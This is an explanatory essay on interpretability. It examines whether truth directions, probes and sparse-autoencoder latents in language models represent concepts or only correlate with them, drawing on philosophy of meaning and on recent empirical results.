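# Whether concepts built from a network's features keep their meaning or only correlate with it

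## What is claimed when a network is said to have a concept

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Many of its results are claims about concepts. For example, a researcher reports that a language model, a network trained to predict text, represents truth, coffee or a bad outcome. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a well-known case in which Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a component of a network's internal vectors that encoded the Golden Gate Bridge. When they emphasised this component, the network's output kept returning to the bridge.

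Claims that a network has a concept of truth have drawn particular attention because they would be so useful if correct. When a language model outputs a falsehood, the output alone often doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact or had it and produced something else. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wanted a technique for determining whether a model believes a given statement. A quantity inside the network that represented truth would be a large step towards one. But the usual evidence shows only that some internal quantity was high for the true statements tested, and those statements may have had other things in common.

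### Activations, directions and probes

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and, at each layer, an activation of 4,096 numbers for each word or word fragment. We can picture each activation as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. h(x) denotes the point that an input x produces at a chosen layer.

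A feature is something inside the network that varies with the input and may carry content. Researchers disagree about what to look for. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space, and the elements of a learned dictionary, all of which are called features in current work. Researchers first favoured single neurons, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts, so attention moved to directions. A direction is given by a vector v in activation space, and the feature's value on an input x is how far the activation h(x) lies along it, v · h(x). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

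To find a direction for truth, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. The simplest kind takes the average activation over true sentences, μ⁺, and subtracts the average over false ones, μ⁻, to get the direction v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. It scores a sentence by taking the dot product of its activation with v, and classifies the sentence as true if it scores higher than the point halfway between the averages. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and true sentences averaged (3, 1) while false ones averaged (1, 1). Then v = (2, 0), and the halfway point, (2, 1), scores 4. A new sentence with activation (2.8, 4) scores 5.6, so the probe classifies it as true. Marks and Tegmark found that probes of this kind generalise about as well as more elaborate ones.

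This procedure uses the truth of the training sentences only to label them, so any other property that sorts them into the same two groups would have produced the same v.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without concept labels, that learns to approximate each activation h as a weighted sum of a few items from a large dictionary. This is written h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are directions and almost every entry of z is zero. Each entry of z is called a latent. Latents are named after training, when a person or an automated pipeline collects the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and looks for what they share. The name therefore still depends on a correlation between the latent and its inputs. Someone can then combine several latents or directions into a constructed concept, which is a high-level concept defined as a combination of features. Any doubt about the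 names of those features also applies to the constructed concept.

### The vehicle and its content

The word "feature" can mean something inside the network or something in the input, and the two senses are often confused. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay that brings philosophy of cognitive science to interpretability researchers, collects examples from two founding papers of the field. Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that weights connect features, which puts features inside the network, but also that neurons recognise dog-related features such as heads, which puts them in the picture. Elhage and colleagues (2022) used "feature" for both the colour red and directions in activation space.

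Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, such as a neuron, a direction or a latent. The content is the object, property or fact that it represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that asking which parts of a network carry content is a different research question from asking which contents they carry.

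The sentence "this model has a truth feature" can be a claim about vehicles or about content. As a claim about vehicles, it means that some direction separates true sentences from false ones, and a probe's good accuracy on new sentences is decent evidence for that. As a claim about content, it means that the direction represents truth, which the probe's accuracy is not enough to show. Philosophers have rival theories of what makes a vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

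Barez and colleagues define a feature associated with a concept as a structure in activation space that is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the concept's presence or expression. Under this definition, calling a structure a feature already implies that it affects what the network does. Many authors use the word for directions that nobody has tested for such an effect, so it helps to check which sense a paper uses.

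### Hearts and kidneys

Two terms can be true of exactly the same things and still differ in meaning. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) defined the extension of a general term as the class of all things the term is true of. He observed that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" perhaps have the same extension, though one term is about an organ that pumps blood and the other is about an organ that filters it.

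"Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" differ in intension, the rule that fixes what a term applies to in every possible situation. June Ku, who works on a formal theory of meaning for use in AI and discusses the same two terms, describes an intension as roughly a function from possible worlds to what the term refers to in each world. The first term would apply to a creature that has a heart and gets rid of its waste through its skin, but the second would not. If no such creature exists, the terms still have the same extension, but their intensions differ.

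Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or property it stands for. "The Evening Star" and "the Morning Star" both refer to the planet Venus, though astronomers had to discover this. Reference is less clear for general terms. We naturally say that "creature with a heart" stands for the property of having a heart, and claims about features need some such way of speaking, but Quine held that general terms do not purport to name anything. He was also suspicious of meanings, and argued that attempts to explain when two expressions mean the same are close to circular. His pair of terms, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", is useful even to someone who shares that suspicion. If the two terms really apply to exactly the same animals, nobody can separate them by examining actual animals, whatever meaning turns out to be.

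Suppose a researcher labels photographs of animals by whether the animal has a heart and finds a direction in a network that sorts them without error. Because hearts and kidneys occur together in these animals, the direction also sorts them without error by whether they have kidneys, and more photographs of real animals will not show which property it represents. An example of an animal with only one of the two organs would help. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over zoologists here, because they can write a description of an animal that never lived and give it to a language model.

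### Four sentences about Paris

Cases that separate truth from properties correlated with it are easy to construct. Four sentences can show the difference between two properties that a direction might track, whether the sentence is true and whether the city and country it mentions belong together.

| Sentence | Is it true? | Do the city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
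| Paris is in Spain | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Spain | yes | no |

The columns agree on the first two rows and disagree on the last two. Let b be +1 when city and country belong together and −1 when they don't, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Then truth, scored the same way, is the product p × b. On affirmative sentences p is +1, so truth and belonging are equal and correlate perfectly, but over all four sentences their correlation is zero. No weighted sum of p and b gives truth, so a network with one feature for negation and another for belonging would still have to combine them non-additively to get anything that tracks truth across the table.

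Marks and Tegmark's datasets include sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France" and their negations. They suggested that a feature such as "close association", as between Beijing and China, might correlate with truth on the affirmative sentences and against it on the negated ones. The probability that the model LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a sentence showed this pattern, correlating with truth at 0.85 on the affirmative city sentences and at −0.63 on the negated ones. For example, after the words "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" the most probable country to follow, although it makes the sentence false. So a probe trained only on affirmative sentences could be detecting truth, association or probability, and its accuracy would look much the same in each case. Poulis and colleagues found that such probes do classify negated sentences backwards in some early layers.

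Experimenters now include the contrast from the start. For example, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses four forms of every fact: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, and negated and false.

### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose someone has found a direction d and calls it the truth direction. They could mean any of the following:

1. d correlates with truth.
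2. d has the extension of "true".
3. d stands for truth.
4. The network uses d as truth.

The correlation claim is that, in the sentences examined, d tended to be high on the true ones. This supports a prediction about further sentences of the same sort, but not about sentences of another sort. Correlation is also very common, even where no cognitive system is involved. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields use the word "representation", describes a permissive usage on which any internal state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. On that usage, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture.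 High accuracy doesn't show which of several correlated properties a probe relies on. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared ordinary concept probes with probes deliberately trained on properties that go with the concept but aren't necessary to it, and concluded that ordinary probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such properties.

d has the extension of "true" if it is above some fixed cut-off on all true sentences and no others, including sentences nobody has tried. A direction that tracks belonging fails this test at the third row of the table, and one clear failure is enough. If the claim holds, a reader may sort actual sentences by d instead of by truth and expect the same result. But this doesn't yet show that d is about truth. If reference books contained no mistakes about which city is in which country, "true" and "in agreement with the reference books" would have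 the same extension among city sentences, and d would fit both. The two extensions would differ if the books were wrong, so someone who wants to catch errors in the books needs to know which of the two d tracks.

If d stands for truth, rather than only correlating with it, then d can be wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes a usage on which information is always true but a representation may not be. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual states carry as much information about the object as anyone's, only scrambled, so attributing the reach to misrepresentation requires a standard for what those states were supposed to indicate. The claim that d stands for truth supplies such a standard. When d is high on "Paris is in Spain", a reader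 who accepts the claim can say that the network has misrepresented the sentence, while a reader who doesn't can say only that d correlates imperfectly with truth.

A direction that stands for truth but sometimes errs does not have the extension of "true", so a later claim among the four need not imply the earlier ones. Each claim still says more about content than the one before and is harder to establish. Whether the definition of representation should include error is disputed. Harding (2023) requires that a representation be capable of misrepresenting, on the ground that misrepresentation should explain a system's failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the requirement, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure on its own. That may be right as a point about definitions, but telling a mistaken model from a deceptive one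 still requires the notion of error.

The use claim concerns whether an internal state affects what the system does. A state can contain easily readable information that is relevant to the system's goals and still have no effect on its behaviour. Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested for this by removing the information that a probe had identified and measuring the effect on behaviour. According to the summary in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that how well a probe performs need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task.

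The network also has to use d *as truth*, so showing that d affects its behaviour is not enough. Suppose a researcher asks a model to label sentences TRUE or FALSE, and raising d while it reads "Paris is in Spain" flips the label to TRUE. We would expect this whether d works as truth or as belonging. The researcher can distinguish the two with "Paris is not in Spain". Raising d should leave that label at TRUE if d works as truth, but turn it to FALSE if d works as belonging, because the network would then process Spain as the country Paris is in.

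A reader who accepts the use claim may expect changes in d to alter the network's behaviour as a change in truth would, at least on the task where this was tested. Harding ties her use criterion to a particular task, and *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes it less general. The restriction seems sensible to me for judging a published result, because a direction that controls TRUE and FALSE labels for city sentences may have no role when the same model writes a story.

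## Building a concept from features and checking what it applies to

A researcher who claims that a network has the concept of coffee can make the claim exact by writing a rule that takes the activation h(x) of a text x and returns yes or no. Such a rule is an explicit definition. Its extension is the set of texts on which it returns yes, and we can compare that set with the texts that really mention coffee. (A theory can also define several concepts at once by their relations to each other.)

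### Four forms of definition

An explicit definition of a concept C usually takes one of four forms:

- A threshold on a probe: x falls under C if w · h(x) + b > 0, where training picks the weights w and the offset b that best fit labelled examples.
- A difference of means: x falls under C if v · h(x) > t, where v is the difference between the average activations with and without C, and t is a cut-off.
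- One latent: x falls under C if z_j(x) > τ, where z_j is a single latent of a sparse autoencoder and τ is often zero.
- A Boolean combination, for example: x falls under C if (z₁(x) > τ₁ or z₂(x) > τ₂) and not z₃(x) > τ₃.

A Boolean combination can define concepts that no single direction can. For the four Paris sentences, a layer might contain a number p that is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 otherwise, and a number b that is +1 when the city and country belong together and −1 otherwise. As before, no weighted sum of p and b tracks truth. But if latent z₁ is active when 1 − p + b > 0 and latent z₂ is active when 1 + p − b > 0, then z₁ is active on every sentence except "Paris is in Spain", and z₂ on every sentence except "Paris is not in France". Only the two true sentences activate both, so "z₁ and z₂" defines truth for these four sentences, although nobody who inspected either latent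 alone would have named it "truth".

Boolean formulas came into the field through work in the opposite direction, from neurons to concepts. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) took a neuron in an image network and searched for a formula of human concepts, such as "(river or lake) and not boat", that described where in the images the neuron was active. According to *CoSy* (2024), their method turns the neuron's activations into a yes-or-no mask and scores a formula by intersection over union, which is the area that the formula and the mask both cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. With 1,000 concepts and three ways to attach another one ("and", "or" and "and not"), there are about nine billion formulas of three concepts, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps only the few best formulas at each length and extends those.

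Later work made the search more thorough. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) scores formulas on chosen ranges of a neuron's activation and proves that its shortcut still finds the best formula within the beam. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) aims to guarantee the optimal formula, and *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) extends the method to open vocabularies.

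### Gaps in a one-latent definition

A definitional reduction defines a high-level concept wholly in lower-level terms, so that the definition can replace the concept. The definition has to fit the texts used to choose it and also give the right answer on other texts, including unusual ones. It can't use the concept it is meant to define, as "the latents that an annotator would call coffee latents" does. It also has to be more than a list of examples. A sparse autoencoder with as many latents as training texts could devote one latent to each text. Joining the latents of all the coffee texts with "or" would then fit the training data perfectly but wouldn't help identify new texts about coffee.

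The simplest way to reduce a concept to features is to equate it with one latent, but a single latent tends to miss some of the cases the concept covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied concepts whose extension nobody disputes, such as "starts with the letter S". They mostly used publicly available sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one of these, the concept "starts with L" had split into two latents, one active on tokens (words or word fragments) that start with a lowercase l and the other on tokens that start with a capital L. This is called feature splitting. It does little harm to a definition, because we can join the two latents with "or". Chanin and colleagues detect it by checking whether a probe restricted to a few latents improves markedly when given one more.

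Absorption is a worse problem. One latent looked like a detector for "starts with S" and scored 0.81 on F1, a measure on which 1 means no misses and no false alarms. It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A different latent, for "short" in its various spellings, was active on that word, and its direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction. That component was about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

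The training objective favors this arrangement because it penalizes the total activity of a sparse autoencoder's latents. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, each present with strength 1. On the word "short", two separate latents incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions reproduces the same activation with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. The word "short" always starts with S, so the main "starts with S" latent can stay inactive there without any loss of information. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy model with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the latent for the broader feature switched off whenever the narrower feature was present.

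"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every autoencoder it tested on a language model, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Its count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakly active. We could repair the definition of "starts with S" by adding the latent for "short", but we would also have to add every other word's latent that has absorbed the letter, and the definition would become a list of words.

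The standards in this literature are also looser than a definition requires. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same first-letter tests and counts a latent as representing a letter if its F1 is above 0.4. A latent could pass even if 59% of its activations were wrong and it missed 59% of the words that start with that letter.

### Concepts as sets of data points

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give a more exact vocabulary for such mismatches. They treat a human concept C as a set of data points, where each point is an activation. On the network's side, they take any group of latents and form the set θ of points on which all of them are active. They then distinguish three grades of match:

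- Detection: θ covers all of C, apart from a part with zero probability.
- Separation: θ covers all of C and no other data point. When the match is imperfect, the error is the probability of the points that belong to one set but not the other.
- Approximation: θ matches C up to an error ε over the whole activation space, including regions where no data lie.

Detection is a weak condition, since a latent that is active on every text detects every concept. Separation means that the rule and the concept have the same extension within the data. Approximation also penalises a rule for covering empty regions around the concept, where unfamiliar inputs might fall. It still doesn't compare intensions, because the account takes the set C as given without defining how C should extend to new cases.

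The set-up yields a geometric test for latents that are active on one side of a flat boundary, the kind Zhang and colleagues mainly work with. Roughly, one such latent can separate C if the smallest convex region around C does not touch the smallest convex region around everything else. A group of latents joined by "and" can separate C if the region around C contains nothing outside C. In the Paris example, one latent fails because the line joining the true sentences crosses the line joining the false ones. Two latents are enough, since no false sentence lies on the line between the true ones. If examples of a concept surround a counterexample, no number of such latents joined by "and" can separate them.

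These theorems establish which latents could exist, but not which ones training produces. In experiments on image data, the best single latent for the tench, a fish, had an F1 of 0.446, and five latents joined by "and" reached 0.768. For one-star sentences in Yelp reviews, using three latents raised F1 from 0.541 to only 0.590. Each latent added with "and" can exclude true examples as well as false ones, so longer definitions are sometimes worse.

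### A worked example

Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts mention coffee, and a candidate definition matches 120 texts, 90 of which mention it. The definition wrongly matches 30 texts, misses 10 and correctly excludes 9,870.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of firings that are correct | 90 / 120 | 75% |
| Recall: share of coffee texts found | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Intersection over union | 90 / (90 + 30 + 10) | 0.69 |
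| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) | 0.82 |
| Accuracy: share of all texts classified correctly | (90 + 9,870) / 10,000 | 99.6% |

The accuracy is almost useless as evidence, because a rule that always answers "no" is 99% accurate even though its recall and its overlap with the concept are zero. The separation error that Zhang and colleagues define has the same weakness. If every text counts equally, this error is one minus the accuracy, so it is 40 / 10,000 = 0.4% for the candidate and only 1% for the rule that always answers "no". For rare concepts we should look at precision and recall, or F1, which Zhang and colleagues use in their experiments.

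The ten texts the candidate missed are worth reading, because the scores in the table don't show which texts they are. The misses could be unrelated, or they could be all the texts containing the word "espresso", which another latent has absorbed.

### Held-out data and separated correlates

The first check is to score the rule on texts that weren't used to choose it. This catches memorisation, but it only shows that the rule works on more texts of the same kind. In Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with b. It was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and such latents generally tended to be active on tokens with the letter in second place. A rule for b scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the whole vocabulary was 0.55. They interpret this as a sign that the autoencoder had learned a nearby concept,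 roughly "the letter near the start", which could not be seen from the held-out score.

The next check uses data in which the concept and a suspected correlate come apart. Perhaps the coffee rule really responds to cafés. To find out, we can write 50 texts of each of four kinds. These results are invented for illustration:

| | Mentions a café | No café |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions coffee | fires on 48 of 50 | fires on 6 of 50 |
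| No coffee | fires on 45 of 50 | fires on 0 of 50 |

The rule now has 54% recall and 55% precision as a definition of "mentions coffee", but 93% recall and 94% precision as a definition of "mentions a café". This is compatible with the earlier scores. If 93 of the original 100 coffee texts also mentioned cafés, the rule would have found about 90 of the 100, and about 33 texts that mentioned cafés but not coffee would account for the 30 false alarms.

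This check is the most informative one for a claim about content, but it only works for correlates that someone has thought of.

### Random labels

A flexible probe can score well by learning the answers from its training set. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose a probe has to tag words by part of speech. It might tag "walk" as a verb only because it has memorised that word. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the procedure, the experimenter assigns every distinct word a random tag, uses that tag wherever the word occurs, and trains a second probe on the result. The measure is then

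selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that gets 97% on the real tags and 95% on random ones has a selectivity of only 2 points (the difference between the two), so we can learn little about the activations from its 97% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy. They also found that probes on two layers of ELMo, an early language model, had similar accuracy but very different selectivity.

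The control task has its own flaws. It always gives "love" the same tag, though in real text the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, which makes the control an odd comparison for a task that requires context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy measures the probe alone. In its experiments, replacing the trained language model with a random one substantially reduced control accuracy, so that accuracy also depends on the activations.

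More recent experiments design the random labels to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have done well by detecting an activation's position in the text and predicting the usual success rate there. The experimenters shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 real probes beat their controls. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Position therefore can't explain the whole result. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences in three small artificial tasks. In the parity task, the control probes stayed within 0.002 of the 0.5 baseline, while the real ones reached at least 0.9997.

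Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property, but this is too strong when the property has a close correlate. Random labels test whether a probe detects a real property of the text, but not which one. On texts where mentions of coffee and cafés nearly always occur together, a café detector would have excellent selectivity for coffee.

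### Random dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of latents, and some will match a given concept by luck. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of the autoencoders' apparent success depends on what they learn.

In one experiment, researchers made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding up about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these, each with 3,200 latents. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most frequent. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well using the wrong directions, and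 it is especially likely to miss rare concepts.

Nobody knows the true directions for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with baselines whose training was restricted. One baseline froze the latents' directions at random values. Another froze the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent. A third let each direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or more (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The baselines scored close to the fully trained autoencoders on the usual tests: 0.87 versus 0.90 for the trained ones on how well verbal labels fit the latents, 0.69 versus 0.72 on predicting a concept from latents, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on editing facts by changing latents.

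The comparison is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than these figures suggest, because the softer version did best and is not very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6, set by training, at right angles to it. With directions fully fixed, editing scores dropped to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the trained autoencoder. With the activating weights fixed, only about 30% of latents got a label score above 0.7. But fully fixed directions matched the trained ones at 0.70 in one comparison of how well the single best latent predicts a concept. For one-latent definitions, this result matters most, because it means such a score is not evidence that the autoencoder has found a direction the network uses for the concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on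 sparse autoencoders.

### Would another sample give the same direction?

If a direction stands for a concept, a second set of examples should yield roughly the same direction. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, tested this for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, spread over 25 topics. For pair i, let Δᵢ be the activation of the pleased message minus that of the annoyed one. For a set S of pairs, the direction d(S) is the average of the Δᵢ, scaled to length 1. They used ten topics to choose a layer, then split the other fifteen at random into two groups, A and B, and computed the cosine

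agreement = d(A) · d(B),

averaged over 100 splits. All pairs on one topic stayed in the same group, so shared topics could not inflate the result.

Across four language models, agreement between the two directions at the last token was 0.737–0.870 for English, 0.589–0.762 for Hausa and 0.101–0.399 for Yoruba. In the lowest case the directions were nearly perpendicular, about 84 degrees apart, but a probe at the same layer predicted sentiment with 62.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Many different directions can sort the same messages better than chance, so a probe's success doesn't show that there is a single "sentiment" direction.

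Part of the disagreement may be noise, because each direction is based on only about 30 pairs. A standard correction, 2r / (1 + r), estimates the agreement expected with twice as many pairs, but it raises the figure from 0.101 to only 0.18. Said and colleagues point out that the correction's assumptions may not hold here.

High agreement can also mislead, because a stable correlate gives a stable direction. In one Yoruba test, the layer with the highest agreement (0.943) had a sentiment direction almost identical to a direction for sentence length (cosine 0.997). Said and colleagues therefore excluded layers where this overlap was 0.15 or more, which removes one known correlate.

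A comparable test for single latents is to reword the text. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They studied autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring latents for each input. For rarely active latents, the rate fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, even though the autoencoders reproduced activations more accurately. After small changes in wording, latents with similar scores replaced those near the cut-off. A latent that supposedly stands for coffee shouldn't depend on phrasing, although a latent for a particular word should become inactive when the paraphrase avoids that word.

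### Testing the label

Researchers often start with a latent instead of a concept and have a language model describe what activates it. The description then needs its own test. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the methods. In the best-known one, from Bills and colleagues (2023), GPT-4 wrote a description for each neuron of GPT-2 XL. A language model then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or higher. Feldhus and Kopf add that even a high score may be due to the predicting model's own skill at spotting patterns.

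Korznikov and colleagues used a simpler version. They gave a model up to 15 texts that strongly activated a latent and had it write a description. A second instance then used the description to sort 100 texts, half of which activated the latent, and its accuracy was the score.

The even split flatters the labels. Suppose a description leads to the right answer on 90% of activating texts and 90% of the others, for a score of 0.90. If the latent is active on 1 text in 100, then among 10,000 texts the description correctly picks out 90 of the 100 activating ones, along with 990 of the 9,900 others. Its precision is 90 / 1,080, or about 8%. Anyone who takes the label as a definition of what the latent responds to would be wrong about most of the texts it covers. (And a label may fit a latent perfectly when the latent has no effect on what the network does.)

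Descriptions of latents and definitions of concepts also do not always match. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, one latent covers all pictures of tigers, but also cars. Someone looking for latents that cover tigers would list it, while someone describing it would say "tigers or cars".

### The strong feature hypothesis

All four forms of definition assume that directions and latents are suitable parts for building concepts. Some interpretability researchers doubt this. They accept that networks represent many things as directions, but they reject the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that everything a network computes consists of operations on directions, each with one simple meaning that people can understand.

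Nobody has a good account of what makes a concept simple. "Dog" might be simple, or it might be a compound of breeds. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large autoencoder could learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red square". We could define "red" by joining the three red latents with "or", and the definition would apply to the right things, but it would misdescribe how the network represents colour.

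Another difficulty is that some internal quantities may have no counterpart in the text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but a list of inputs on which the counter is high would look meaningless.

The deepest objection is that a system can have knowledge without having an internal item that stands for it. A chess program may choose one move over another because it searched 200 moves ahead, without any part of it representing the reason. If a network's grasp of a concept is spread over many procedures like this, no combination of latents defines the concept. There is also a threat of regress, because if a network recognises Arabic using an Arabic feature, something must still compute that feature, and further features can't explain this forever. The argument shows that some abilities don't consist in having features, but not which concepts lack them, so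 a definition of a particular concept may still be correct.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from one large dictionary, and prove that under certain conditions this dictionary is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many features on some text. The theory can be tested because it implies that smaller autoencoders should find the most common of these atomic features, and larger ones should keep them and add rarer ones.

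Researchers trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent autoencoders had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger autoencoder. Independently chosen random directions in so many dimensions would almost never match this closely, so the result is evidence of stable structure. Autoencoders trained on different data shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

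The theory also predicts that broad features which split in a mid-sized autoencoder return in a large one. Peng and colleagues saw this for words beginning with "a". The mid-size dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller autoencoders more active latents per text, which suggests that splitting may largely come from limiting active latents too tightly. But Huang and colleagues found that allowing more active latents makes rare latents less stable under paraphrase.

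However, stable units may not be human concepts. Zhang and colleagues compared letters with the latents that best covered them in 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, and only 5% of the pairs matched even approximately. They suggest treating latents as reusable constraints, which people can combine into concepts, rather than as a dictionary with one entry per concept. On this view, we give up the strong feature hypothesis but can still try to build definitions, though we shouldn't expect them to be short or to exist for every concept we care about.

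### Concepts that coincide in every test

Suppose a rule for C passes every check above, and another concept K applies to exactly the same texts as C among those used. Precision, recall and overlap depend only on which of these texts the rule picks out and which the concept applies to, so they are the same for K as for C. Training on these texts would also produce the same probe for both concepts, with the same selectivity and split-half agreement. For this reason, Peng and colleagues have to assume that features don't always occur together. If two features coincided exactly in the training data, no autoencoder could disentangle them.

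Testing more texts helps only if C and K differ on some of them. A researcher who suspects that the concept tracks cafés rather than coffee can test texts about coffee at home, but this rules out one rival and there are always others. If 20 texts remain untested, there are 2²⁰ ways to sort them into those the concept applies to and those it doesn't, so over a million sets fit every result so far. Most of these sets are arbitrary and have no name, which is a good reason to prefer "mentions coffee", but that reason doesn't come from the tests.

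Perhaps every actual creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues adopt the view that a concept is the set of its instances, so "has a heart" and "has a kidney" would then be one concept. Anyone who thinks they are still two concepts needs something besides their instances to determine which one a feature stands for.

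## Defining a concept by its relations to other concepts

If we define a heart as the organ that pumps blood, the definition applies to hearts and not kidneys, even if every animal with one has the other. We could try the same with concepts in a network by writing down how truth relates to negation, or how preferences relate to choices, and then looking for internal features that relate to each other in the same way.

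### Lewis's method

The philosopher David Lewis gave a general method for such definitions in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). He built on work by Frank Ramsey, so the results are known as Ramsey–Lewis definitions. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) he illustrated the method with a detective story. A detective explains a murder to the people in a country house: X, Y and Z conspired, Y set a time bomb in the attic at 11:17, X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard the names X, Y and Z before, but they can gather from the story what the names mean. The method has four steps:

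1. Write the theory as one sentence, T(X, Y, Z), and separate its new terms (here X, Y and Z) from the old terms, which the audience already understands.
2. Replace each new term with a variable to get the formula T(x, y, z). Any three people who make the formula true are a realization of the theory.
3. State that the theory has exactly one realization.
4. Let each new term name the matching member of that realization, so that X is whoever comes first in the only trio that makes T(x, y, z) true.

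If the trio turns out to be Plum, Peacock and Mustard, it follows logically that X is Plum. The story describes X partly by what X did with Z, but this isn't circular, because we look for all three people at once. The definition also gives each name an intension. In any possible world where exactly one trio fits the story, X names the first member of that trio.

Lewis applied the method to machines too. Suppose a theory describes a machine's unknown states only by rules such as "in state s₁, this input leads to state s₂ and that output". Someone who later opens the machine can look for physical states that follow the rules. Lewis thought we could reasonably expect a complete account of the mechanism to leave no room for a second set of states that also follow them. His method depends on this. If two trios fit the detective's story, he held, the names refer to nobody. (Rudolf Carnap had proposed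 that they refer to one of the trios, without settling which.)

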